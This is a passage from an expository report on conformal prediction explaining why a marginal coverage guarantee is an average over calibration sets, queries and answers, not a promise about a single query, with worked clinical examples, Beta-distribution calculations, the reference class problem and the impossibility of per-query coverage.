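# Marginal coverage guarantees and their misreading as promises about single queries

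## How a prediction set gets its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that replace a model's single answer with a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers or, when the answer is a number, an interval. The set contains the correct answer at a rate the user picks in advance, say 90% or 95%. The methods work with any model, including one whose inner workings nobody can inspect, and they are distribution-free, meaning the guarantee holds whatever distribution the data come from. A related group of methods, risk control, bounds an average loss, such as the share of false claims in a text. The conformal guarantee is a theorem with a short proof, but its percentage can easily be misread as a statement about a single query when it is an average over many.

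Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the method in the late 1990s. In *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness* (1999), Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders complained that most learning algorithms output predictions with no measure of confidence. Most people now use a version that takes less computation, which Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues introduced in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002).

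*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the limits of this guarantee with a visit to the doctor. The doctor enters a new patient's age, family history and current symptoms, and a model trained on earlier patients predicts, with a 95% guarantee, that a drug will lower the patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The guarantee means that at least 95% of such predictions will be correct on average over all the patients who might come to the clinic. A patient will naturally take it to mean more, that people with the same age, history and symptoms have a 95% chance of falling within their predicted range. But Barber and colleagues point out that the chance could be 0% for every patient under 25, if the chance for older patients is enough above 95% to make up for it.

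Slight over-coverage of a large group can hide severe under-coverage of a small one. Suppose that patients under 25 account for 4% of visits and that the range is wrong for all of them. If the range is right for about 99% of the other visits (0.95/0.96), the clinic's overall coverage is still 95%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports the same effect in predictions of Alzheimer's progression, where over-coverage of the well-predicted majority hid under-coverage of high-risk patients.

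### From a model to a set

The calculation behind the 95% is simple, and working through it shows where the averaging happens. The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Train a model on one part of the data, or take a model that somebody else has trained.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number saying how badly a candidate answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for a query with features $x$. Higher is worse. Compute this score for each of the $n$ examples in a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that played no part in the training.
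3. Choose the miscoverage level $\alpha$, the share of failures to allow. Sort the $n$ scores and take the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$. (The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.)
4. For a new query, try every possible answer and keep those that score at or below $\hat{q}$.

The user is free to choose the score in step 2. When the answer is a number, the usual first choice is the distance between the candidate and the model's prediction, $s(x,y) = |y - \hat{f}(x)|$. The set is then the interval $\hat{f}(x) \pm \hat{q}$, which has the same width for every patient. If blood pressure responds more erratically to the drug in patients under 25, a width that suits the clinic as a whole will be too narrow for them. Dividing the distance by an estimate of the noise at $x$ lets the width vary from patient to patient. This often helps in practice, but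 the theorem still gives the same coverage guarantee.

When the answer is one of several categories, a simple score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate. As Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, a neural network produces these probabilities by rescaling the activations of its last layer to lie between 0 and 1, and nothing in that step makes them match real frequencies. The calibration set is therefore still needed to check the model's output against real outcomes.

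Here is a worked case with invented numbers. A model looks at photographs of skin and chooses among four diagnoses. The calibration set has 99 photographs with known diagnoses, and the target is 90%, so $\alpha = 0.10$. The threshold is the score with rank $\lceil 0.90 \times 100 \rceil = 90$, the 90th smallest of the 99. Suppose that this score is 0.80. A diagnosis then gets into the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. For one new photograph the result looks like this:

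| Candidate diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | At or below 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.52 | 0.48 | yes |
| Psoriasis | 0.27 | 0.73 | yes |
| Melanoma | 0.14 | 0.86 | no |
| Ringworm | 0.07 | 0.93 | no |

The prediction set is {eczema, psoriasis}. For a clearer photograph, where the model gave one diagnosis a probability of 0.97, the set would contain only that diagnosis. It would contain all four diagnoses if the model gave them probabilities of 0.31, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20.

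### Why the correct answer gets in 90% of the time

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new query are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list, which are not independent. The proof therefore assumes exchangeability rather than the stronger condition of independent draws from one population. The assumption fails if the calibration photographs come from one hospital and the queries from another with different patients or cameras, and then even the average guarantee no longer holds.

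We add a hundredth score to the 99 calibration scores: the score of the new photograph's correct diagnosis. Since that diagnosis is unknown, we can't tell which of the four scores in the table this is, but the argument only requires that it be one of them, which is true if the correct diagnosis is among the four. None of the hundred cases was used in training, so the same fixed formula turns each case into a score, and the hundred scores are exchangeable because the cases are. If we ignore ties for now, the new score has probability 1/100 of taking each rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100 (the largest).

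The set contains the correct diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis's score is at or below the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If it is, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so its rank among all 100 scores is at most 90. If it is not, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, so its rank is at least 91. The set therefore contains the correct diagnosis exactly when the new score's rank is between 1 and 90, which has probability 90/100.

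For the general case, write $X_{n+1}$ for the features of the new query, $Y_{n+1}$ for its correct answer and $C(X_{n+1})$ for the prediction set. With $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and no ties,

$$P\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} = P\{\text{rank of the new score} \le k\} = \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves the result in several ways, of which this is the most elementary. Ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, rounding adds at most $1/(n+1)$ to the target, which is about 0.2 percentage points for a calibration set of 500. A method with a 90% target then has coverage of at least 90% and only slightly more.

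The proof also shows why step 3 uses $n+1$ instead of $n$. With ten calibration examples and a 90% target, the new score has eleven equally likely ranks. A threshold at the ninth smallest calibration score would therefore give a coverage of only 9/11, about 82%, so the formula sets it at the tenth smallest, for a coverage of 10/11, about 91%. With only eight examples, the formula gives the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The threshold is then infinite by convention, and the set meets the guarantee by containing every possible answer, which makes it uninformative.

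The guarantee also holds when the model is bad, because the argument doesn't require good scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider the extreme case where the scores are random noise. The sets then hold a random selection of the possible answers, large enough to reach the target. In the skin example, each of the four diagnoses would be included with probability 90%, and the average set would contain 3.6 of them. A 90% guarantee is therefore no evidence that the model can distinguish between the diagnoses. The size of the sets is much better evidence of that.

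### Where the patient drops out of the proof

The query's features, here the photograph, matter only when the model turns them into scores. After that, the proof uses only the rank. The rank is uniform if we know nothing about the query except that it comes from the same population as the calibration examples. If we also specify that the new patient is under 25, while the other 99 can be any age, the new patient is no longer interchangeable with them and the rank need not be uniform.

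Suppose the blood-pressure clinic has a 90% target and 99 earlier patients in its calibration set. Of the hundred patients, counting the new one, 12 are under 25, and the ten largest scores all belong to people in this group. Before anybody looks at the new patient's age, that patient is equally likely to be any of the hundred, so the range misses with probability 10/100, as the theorem requires. Once the doctor sees that the patient is under 25, the chance of a miss is 10 in 12, and for an older patient it is zero. All three figures are correct, but the one on the label doesn't take into account the patient's age, which the doctor knows.

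Sometimes the difference is visible in the set itself. The set with all four diagnoses is certain to contain the correct one, so 90% is too low for that photograph. The figure can also be too high. With a sharper model, the 90th smallest score might be 0.60, and a diagnosis would then need a probability of at least 0.40 to be included. A photograph to which this model assigns probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 gets an empty set, which cannot contain the correct diagnosis. A label giving this set a 90% probability of being right would be false, even though the method is working as the theorem describes. Most sets fall between these extremes, and for those the reader has no such clue.

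### The two guarantees as formulas

Barber and colleagues write the two readings of the doctor's statement as two definitions. Researchers usually call the stronger one conditional coverage, but this report uses the plainer term "per-query coverage".

| | Marginal coverage | Per-query coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $P\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} \ge 1-\alpha$ | $P\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\} \ge 1-\alpha$ |
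| Must hold for | every distribution of the data | every distribution of the data and almost every $x$ |
| Random quantities | the labelled data, the new query's features, its correct answer | the labelled data, the new query's correct answer |
| Fixed quantities | none | the new query's features |

("Almost every $x$" allows exceptions only on a collection of feature values that has probability zero.)

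The probability in the left column is taken "over everything that is random" (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*). Each repetition draws a fresh set of labelled patients, computes the threshold from them, draws a new patient from the same population, and observes that patient's response to the drug. The 95% is the long-run share of repetitions in which the prediction set contains the response. In the right column, the new patient's recorded features stay fixed across repetitions. The labelled data used to compute the threshold still vary, and so does the response, since two people with identical records can react differently to a drug. Neither column describes the coverage a clinic gets from its one calibration set, which will be somewhat above or below the target.

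The two quantities are related by simple averaging. If the features can take only $K$ different values $x_1, \dots, x_K$, then

$$P\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} P\{X_{n+1} = x_j\} \cdot P\{Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x_j\}.$$

Marginal coverage is the mean of the per-query coverages, weighted by how common each kind of query is. A method with per-query coverage therefore also has marginal coverage. But a mean of 95% guarantees very little about the coverage of individual kinds of query. It guarantees least for rare kinds, such as the 4% of patients under 25, because they have little weight in the mean.

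When the features vary continuously, no method can guarantee the coverage in the right-hand column for every distribution and still produce useful sets. Such a guarantee has long been possible under assumptions about the distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of the prediction interval from ordinary least-squares regression. If the answer is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise, with the same variance for everyone, the textbook 95% interval has coverage of exactly 95% at every $x$, and a doctor could quote that figure for patients with a particular set of features. This may be part of why the per-query reading comes so easily to people with some training in statistics, since it was correct for the first prediction interval they learned about. But it was correct because of the linear model, and few people would vouch for such a model of how patients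 respond to a drug. Conformal prediction doesn't assume one, so its guarantee is the one in the left column.

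## What the stated percentage averages over

Marginal coverage averages over three things at once: the calibration set, the query and the answer. Write $D$ for the calibration set, $X$ for the query's features and $Y$ for its correct answer. Then

$$P\{Y \in C(X)\} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\,P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X, D\}\,\big]\Big].$$

The innermost probability holds the query and the calibration set fixed, so only the answer can vary. The middle average is over queries, and the outer one is over calibration sets. A 90% guarantee constrains only the result after both averages. But a clinic has one calibration set, and a patient has one record and usually one diagnosis, so it helps to remove the averages one at a time.

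### One calibration set

Most deployers calibrate once and then apply the same threshold to every query. Their coverage from then on is the calibration-conditional coverage, the average over queries for the one calibration set they used. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that this number varies from one calibration set to another but is fixed once calibration is over. If the 99 patients in a clinic's calibration set happened to be easy to predict, the clinic will apply a threshold that is too low to every later patient.

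The size of this effect follows from a short argument. Suppose the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution. Replace each score by its percentile, the share of the population with a lower score. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the scores. The prediction set contains the correct answer when the new score is at or below the threshold, so the coverage is simply the threshold's own percentile. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the coverage is therefore the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers. That quantity has a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for random proportions. In general,

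$$P\{Y \in C(X) \mid D\} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

For the 99 examples, this distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The argument requires independent draws, a stronger assumption than the exchangeability behind the marginal guarantee. It requires continuous scores only for the exact equality, since ties can only shift the distribution upwards, as Hulsman (2022) proves in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. Hulsman also traces the idea to 1941, when the statistician Samuel Wilks used ordered samples in the same way to build tolerance regions.

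The marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while its lower tail determines how often a calibration turns out badly, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes. For a 90% target the formula gives these figures:

| Calibration examples | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
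| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 99 | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 6.0% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

The chance of landing anywhere below the stated 90% is much larger. With 99 examples it is 46%.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how much coverage varied between calibration sets, using microscope images of colon tissue. Their model assigned each image to one of nine tissue types, two of them linked to colorectal cancer. They trained it on 10,000 images and split the rest into two parts. They cut the first part into small calibration sets, with sizes that included 10, 50 and 200 images, and set a threshold from each with $\alpha = 0.10$. They then measured each threshold's coverage on the second part. Averaged over calibration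 sets, coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. But with 10 images, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

The 19% is easy to check. With ten examples, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% only if all ten lie in the lowest 85% of the population's scores. This has probability $0.85^{10} \approx 0.197$. The calculation doesn't depend on the tissue or the model, so another model and another kind of image would have given about the same result. The experiment demonstrates the Beta distribution well, but it doesn't reveal any weakness peculiar to medical images.

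Kladny and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that the marginal guarantee has no implications for a single calibration set. If coverage averages 90%, few calibration sets can have coverage near zero, and under independent sampling the calibration size alone determines how coverage varies from set to set. But they rightly warn that, because the marginal theorem holds for calibration sets of any size, a deployer may conclude that size doesn't matter. If a thousand hospitals each calibrated on ten images, their average coverage would be about 91%, but about 197 of them would have coverage below 85% without knowing it.

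Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, a paper whose conference version dates from 2012, gives a guarantee for the single calibration set. It has two parameters: a miss rate $E$ that the deployer is willing to accept, and a probability $\delta$ of drawing a calibration set that leads to a higher one. For a method run at miscoverage level $\alpha$,

$$P_D\big\{\,P\{Y \in C(X) \mid D\} \ge 1 - E\,\big\} \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad E \ge \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

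With 99 examples, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $E = 0.223$, so the deployer can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 77.7%. This lower bound is loose because the last step of the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound on how far an average of independent trials deviates from its expectation. Vovk also gives a version that omits this step and uses the exact binomial probability. It raises the lower bound to 84.7%, the best possible for continuous scores.

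A deployer can also choose the threshold so that coverage is at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 99 examples, this means taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The chance of ending up below 90% then drops from 46% to 2.5%, but average coverage rises to 95% and users get larger sets. With fewer than 29 examples, even the largest score isn't high enough to give that confidence, and the set would have to include every possible answer.

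*Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) tightens Vovk's simple formula for small values of $\alpha$. Vovk's allowance for bad luck, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, is the same for a 99% target as for a 90% target. Duchi replaces it with an allowance of order $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$, which shrinks along with $\alpha$, and shows that no smaller order is possible. With 1,000 examples, a 99% target and $\delta = 0.05$, Vovk's simple formula guarantees coverage of 95.1% and Duchi's 97.7%. For the 99 examples with a 90% target there is no gain. The exact Beta distribution is tighter than both formulas, so a deployer with a single threshold has little need of them. Duchi's argument has the advantage of extending to thresholds that vary with the query's features. It does not extend to the original form of conformal prediction, which uses the same examples for training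 and calibration and which, Duchi notes, cannot achieve guarantees of this type.

A deployer needs fresh labelled cases to measure its actual coverage, and these add more chance variation. Hulsman calculates that, after calibration on 99 examples and an audit of 100 new cases, the share of audited cases that are covered has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the calibration alone. An audit result of 84% is therefore weak evidence that the software is faulty, and also weak evidence that the clinic's coverage is really 90%.

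### The mix of queries

A very large calibration set makes the first problem disappear, and coverage is then 90% on average over queries. To see what this implies for individual queries, write $p(x)$ for the per-query coverage at features $x$. The miss rate $1 - p(X)$ is never negative and averages at most $\alpha$. Suppose that more than a share $\delta$ of queries had a miss rate above $\alpha/\delta$. Those queries alone would then add more than $\delta \cdot \alpha/\delta = \alpha$ to the average, which is impossible. Therefore

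$$P_X\Big\{\,p(X) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\delta}\,\Big\} \ge 1-\delta.$$

This is Markov's inequality, which Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies to prediction sets. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.20$, at least 80% of queries have coverage of 50% or more. Nothing stronger follows from the average alone, since coverage of 50% for a fifth of the queries and 100% for the others averages 90%. At $\delta = 0.10$ the bound on coverage reaches zero, so the sets could miss the correct answer every time for one query in ten without violating the 90% guarantee.

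The bound gets weaker if the deployer has only one calibration set. Colombo combines the bound with Vovk's formula by adding a margin $\gamma$ to $\alpha$ and subtracting $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$ from the probability. With 1,000 calibration examples and $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound for $\delta = 0.20$ becomes coverage of at least 25%, with probability about 79% over queries and calibration sets together.

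Real methods may do much better than this, and Colombo proposes the variance of $p(X)$ as a measure of how much better. If every query had the same coverage, the variance would be zero. The largest value it can have with a 90% target is $\alpha(1-\alpha) = 0.09$, when coverage is 100% for nine queries in ten and 0% for the tenth. Cantelli's inequality, a relative of Markov's that uses the variance, gives

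$$P_X\Big\{\,p(X) \ge 1-\alpha-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(p(X))\,(1-\delta)/\delta}\,\Big\} \ge 1-\delta.$$

With a variance of 0.01, at least 80% of queries would have coverage of 70% or more, instead of Markov's 50%. This improvement depends on knowing the variance. If the deployer has to assume the worst case of 0.09, the 80% falls to 30%, and the worst-case bound never beats Markov's when $\delta$ is larger than $\alpha$.

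Colombo estimated how much coverage varied across queries for four conformal methods on four public datasets: photographs of objects, forest types, crime rates and aerofoil noise. The target was 95%, so the largest possible variance at that average was 0.0475. The estimates ranged from 0.007 to 0.015, or a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points around the average. Methods that adapt to the difficulty of the query had no clear advantage. On the aerofoil data, the variance was 0.013 for the plain fixed-width interval and 0.015 for quantile regression, an adaptive method. Across random splits of the data, these estimates had standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.006.

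These estimates may be inaccurate. Nobody can observe the coverage of a single query, so Colombo estimated it from the share of hits among the query's nearest neighbours in the data. The number of neighbours was the logarithm of the number of examples, about 5 for 200 examples and 9 for 10,000. Even if every query had coverage of exactly 95%, a share computed from 5 hits or misses would have a variance of about $0.95 \times 0.05 / 5 = 0.0095$, and one computed from 9 would have a variance of about 0.005. Much of the reported variance could be this noise. Averaging over neighbours also causes an error in the other direction, because it smooths out any failure confined to a smaller region. The figures are compatible with fairly even coverage, but they can't rule out a rare kind of query with very bad coverage.

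A made-up example shows why this matters to the people who use a system. Suppose that it receives two kinds of question. Routine questions are 90% of the traffic, and the prediction set contains the correct answer for 95% of them. Hard questions are the other 10%, with coverage of only 45%. The average is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.45 = 0.90.$$

If hard questions grow to 40% of the traffic, the same system with the same threshold has an average coverage of $0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.75$. Coverage for each kind of question is unchanged. The average differs only because the mix of questions has changed, which violates the exchangeability that the guarantee assumes.

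A user who asks only hard questions gets 45% coverage. The traffic as a whole may match the calibration set perfectly, and the operator's 90% may be correct, but this user's questions are a different mixture from the operator's. The user's coverage won't rise to 90% over time, because the routine questions that bring the average up to 90% come from other people. Measured gaps between real subgroups can also be large.

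A change in the mix of queries can also raise coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates answers that are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation that rises from 1 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$. After calibration on 500 examples spread evenly over this range, the method gives the interval $\pm 2.51$ for every query and has coverage of 90.0%. When the queries shift towards $x = 0$, where the answers vary less, coverage with the same interval rises to 94.6%. Recalibrating on the new mix narrows the interval to $\pm 2.13$ and returns coverage to 90.0%.

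For the noisiest queries, those at $x = 1$, the normal distribution gives coverage of 79% with the first interval and 71% after recalibration. By following the procedure correctly, the operator has restored the advertised figure but left the people with these queries worse off, although nothing about their queries has changed.

### One fixed answer

The innermost probability is taken over the answer alone. In the blood-pressure example it makes sense as a frequency, since the response to the drug can vary. But many questions have a single correct answer, such as the year in which two countries signed a treaty. Once the calibration set is also fixed, nothing random remains, and the prediction set either contains the right year or doesn't. Coverage for that question is therefore either 100% or 0%.

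If all of a system's questions have fixed answers, an average of 90% means that the sets contain the answer to nine questions in ten and miss the answer to the tenth. This is the extreme case of Colombo's bound, with the largest possible variance. It is normal for questions with fixed answers, although it looked like a contrived worst case when the answers could vary. A new calibration set would make a difference only to questions whose correct answer scores close to the threshold.

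Statisticians argued about this over confidence intervals long before conformal prediction. A confidence interval is a range, computed from a random sample, for a fixed but unknown quantity such as a city's average income in a given year. Before anyone draws the sample, the ends of a 95% interval are random, and there is a 95% probability that they will enclose the true value. Afterwards the ends are fixed numbers, and the true value either lies between them or doesn't. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced these intervals in the 1930s, refused to apply the 95% to the finished interval. In a reply to the statistician Ronald Fisher, Neyman (1956) wrote that valid probability statements about random variables "usually cease to be valid" when particular values replace the variables.

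Neyman justified the 95% in a 95% confidence interval by the long run. Statisticians who always follow the procedure will be right in about 95% of their statements, even if every statement is about a different quantity. The same reading works for prediction sets, except that Neyman's long run uses a fresh sample for each statement. If a doctor used a separately calibrated tool with 90% stated coverage for every patient, about 90% of the sets would be right. But when a doctor uses one tool all year, every set depends on the same calibration examples, so the long-run rate is whatever coverage that single calibration happened to produce, averaged over the patients who come in.

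Hullman and colleagues explicitly compare coverage guarantees with confidence intervals. In their view, people who apply the coverage figure to a specific prediction set overlook the variation between calibration sets and between kinds of query.

The misreading is more forgivable for prediction sets. The city's average income is a constant, whereas a patient's response to a drug lies in the future and may be undetermined when the doctor reads out the range. The probability that the response will fall within that range may well be strictly between 0% and 100%, but it need not equal the stated percentage.

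### Which queries count as similar

"90% for this query" could mean that the set comes from a procedure that is right 90% of the time. That is correct, subject to the qualifications about calibration and traffic, but patients usually want to know how often the range is right for people like them. That frequency depends on which people are counted as similar.

In the blood-pressure clinic example, 12 of the hundred patients, counting the new one, are under 25, and all ten misses are among these 12. Suppose also that 50 of the hundred are women, five of whom are under 25, and that three of those five are among the misses. The new patient is a 23-year-old woman.

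| Class that the new patient belongs to | Patients in the class | Range correct for |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 90% |
| Women | 50 | 94% |
| Patients under 25 | 12 | 17% |
| Women under 25 | 5 | 40% |

All four percentages about her are correct. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this ambiguity the problem of the reference class. The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as a limiting frequency in a long sequence of events. He held that an event has a probability only as a member of such a sequence, and that one event can belong to several sequences with different probabilities.

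A narrower class uses more information about the patient but contains fewer people. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable data exist. The 40% for women under 25 already rests on only five people, and if the doctor adds the patient's weight, job and medical history, the patient will soon be the only member of the class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats a philosophers' example of the same problem. Alfred attended a rodeo where 99% of the spectators hadn't paid. Among the former boy scouts there the figure was 10%, and among the Canadians 33%. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout, so the class that combines the two facts contains no one else, and the data provide no basis for preferring one of the three figures.

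Interpreting the 90% as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not remove the difficulty. It seems reasonable that someone who knows only that the query comes from the right population should be 90% confident that the set is correct. But a doctor always knows more than that, and it isn't obvious which of the further facts should change the number or by how much. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability, including the subjective one, faces some version of this problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) concludes that the real question in medicine is which objective considerations ought to constrain a doctor's degree of belief, and that choosing between interpretations of probability doesn't answer it.

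Even if each query has a true probability, the data may not reveal it. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No record of past rainfall could distinguish between the two worlds. The same is true of coverage when each query occurs only once. A log in which 90% of the sets were correct fits a world where every set had a 90% chance of being correct equally as well as a world where 90% of the sets were certain to be correct and the rest were certain to be wrong. The log becomes evidence for the second world only when somebody finds a feature, such as being under 25, that predicts the misses.

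*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this need not be a problem, because different prediction methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, and one can choose a method whose figures hold on the sets one cares about. This is sensible advice for a hospital that wants its percentages to hold for patients under 25 and for women. It makes the choice of class explicit, and somebody has to take responsibility for it. But the 23-year-old woman still belongs to both groups, and the hospital, rather than the woman herself, chooses between them.

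Roth and Tolbert defend a position in between. They concede that the problem has no statistical solution for a single person but argue that it shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. Suppose two models assign clearly different probabilities to many patients. These patients fall into two groups, those for whom the first model's probability is higher and those for whom it is lower. At least one group is large enough that counting its outcomes will show one of the models to be wrong, and that model can then be corrected. Repeating this leaves two models that agree about almost everyone.

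Two auditors who disagree about a prediction set's coverage could use the same procedure, collecting the patients in dispute and counting how often the range contained the true value. If the 23-year-old woman is the only patient still in dispute, they would have only one hit or one miss, which is compatible with coverage of 94%, 17% or 40%.

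## Why no method can promise coverage for every query

Per-query coverage of 90% would mean at least 90% coverage for every exact combination of features. Every class of patients would then also have at least 90% coverage, and nobody would have to choose between classes. But Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee per-query coverage except by reporting sets too large to be useful. Vovk proved a version of this result that also applies to questions with a fixed list of possible answers.

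The theorem has three premises:

- The guarantee must hold for every distribution of the data.
- The method learns from a finite number of labelled examples, which are independent draws from the same distribution as the new query.
- The exact features of the new query have probability zero, as any exact value of a continuous measurement does. No labelled example will then match the query exactly.

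If the answer is a number, the set for almost every such query has infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so its expected length is infinite. If the answer is one of several categories, every candidate, however implausible, is in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With four diagnoses and $\alpha = 0.10$, the set's expected size is therefore at least 3.6. Random scores also gave sets averaging 3.6 diagnoses, so under this guarantee a good model can't produce smaller sets on average than a useless one.

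The theorem applies to any rule that turns labelled examples and a query into a set, so switching from conformal prediction to Bayesian intervals or a language model's own statements of confidence doesn't avoid it.

### The proof for four diagnoses

Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof, which we can apply to the skin example. Suppose that pixel values are continuous, so that no photograph occurs twice, and that some method guarantees 90% coverage for every photograph under every distribution. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $x_0$ one particular photograph.

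1. Invent a second distribution, $\tilde{P}$, that agrees with $P$ everywhere except at $x_0$. There, each of the four diagnoses has probability 1/4.
2. The guarantee covers every distribution, so it must hold at $x_0$ under $\tilde{P}$. Since the correct diagnosis there is a random pick from the four, the chance that the set contains it is the expected size of the set divided by four. The expected size is therefore at least $4 \times 0.90 = 3.6$.
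3. Now compare the labelled examples that the method would see under $P$ and under $\tilde{P}$. The two distributions differ only at $x_0$, and with probability 1 none of the examples is $x_0$. The examples therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and so does the set that the method computes from them. Its expected size is at least 3.6 under $P$ as well.

If a numerical answer at $x_0$ is uniform over an interval of length $L$, the same steps show that the prediction set at $x_0$ has an expected length of at least $0.90\,L$. This holds for every $L$, so the expected length is infinite.

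Tibshirani and colleagues phrase the argument in terms of hypothesis tests. A prediction set leaves out the answers that a test rejects. If two hypotheses produce the same data, a test that wrongly rejects one at most 10% of the time can't reject the other more often.

One objection is that the usual definition of per-query coverage allows exceptions with a total probability of zero, and a single photograph could be such an exception. Tibshirani and colleagues avoid this by requiring coverage at every possible $x$. Angelopoulos and colleagues keep the usual definition but change the invented distribution. With a small probability $\epsilon$, their version produces the photograph $x_0$ with a fixed diagnosis, say melanoma, and otherwise it draws from $P$. The photograph now has positive probability, so it can't be an exception, and the set for $x_0$ must include melanoma at least 90% of the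 time. But if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 examples has only a 0.1% chance of containing the added case. The method must therefore include melanoma almost as often when all the data come from $P$. Letting $\epsilon$ shrink to zero shows that it must do so at least 90% of the time under $P$ too, and the same holds for the other three diagnoses.

The same argument, in reverse, shows how a useful method can fail. Suppose a method includes melanoma in the set for this photograph in only 5% of repeated calibrations. If this exact photograph always shows melanoma, the method's coverage for it is 5%, and the clinic cannot tell from any calibration set whether that is the case.

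Three attempts to rescue the guarantee fail for reasons that the proofs make plain.

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, by the theorem, the sets must be uninformative under every distribution with continuous features, including the smoothest. A method therefore cannot give narrow sets on well-behaved data and very wide ones only when the data look erratic.

Collecting more unlabelled queries doesn't help either. Step 1 changes the answers but not how often each query occurs, so the proof holds even if the operator knows the exact distribution of queries.

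The problem remains even if every question has a single correct answer. The planted photograph also has a single correct diagnosis, so the version by Angelopoulos and colleagues still applies. A system that answers factual questions therefore faces the same limit as a doctor predicting blood pressure.

The bound is also tight. A method that, regardless of the photograph, reports all four diagnoses with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise has a per-query coverage of exactly 90% and an expected set size of 3.6.

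### Coverage for every group above a minimum size

The proof relies on queries that never recur. Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker promise was possible for groups large enough to appear in the sample. This promise requires coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the range must be right for at least 95% of the patients in any group with at least a tenth of all patients.

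There is a crude way to achieve this. By the averaging argument behind Markov's inequality, a method with an overall miss rate of at most $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$, or 99.5% marginal coverage, satisfies the requirement automatically. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. Write $L_P(c)$ for the smallest average length that intervals with marginal coverage $c$ could have if somebody knew the true distribution $P$. When the features are continuous, any method that satisfies the requirement has

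$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] \;\ge\; \inf_{0 \le t \le 1} \frac{1-\alpha}{1-t\alpha}\, L_P(1 - t\alpha\delta).$$

The variable $t$ accounts for methods that sometimes deliberately report an empty set and use wider intervals otherwise. At $t=1$ there are no deliberate empty sets, and the bound is the length of the 99.5% interval.

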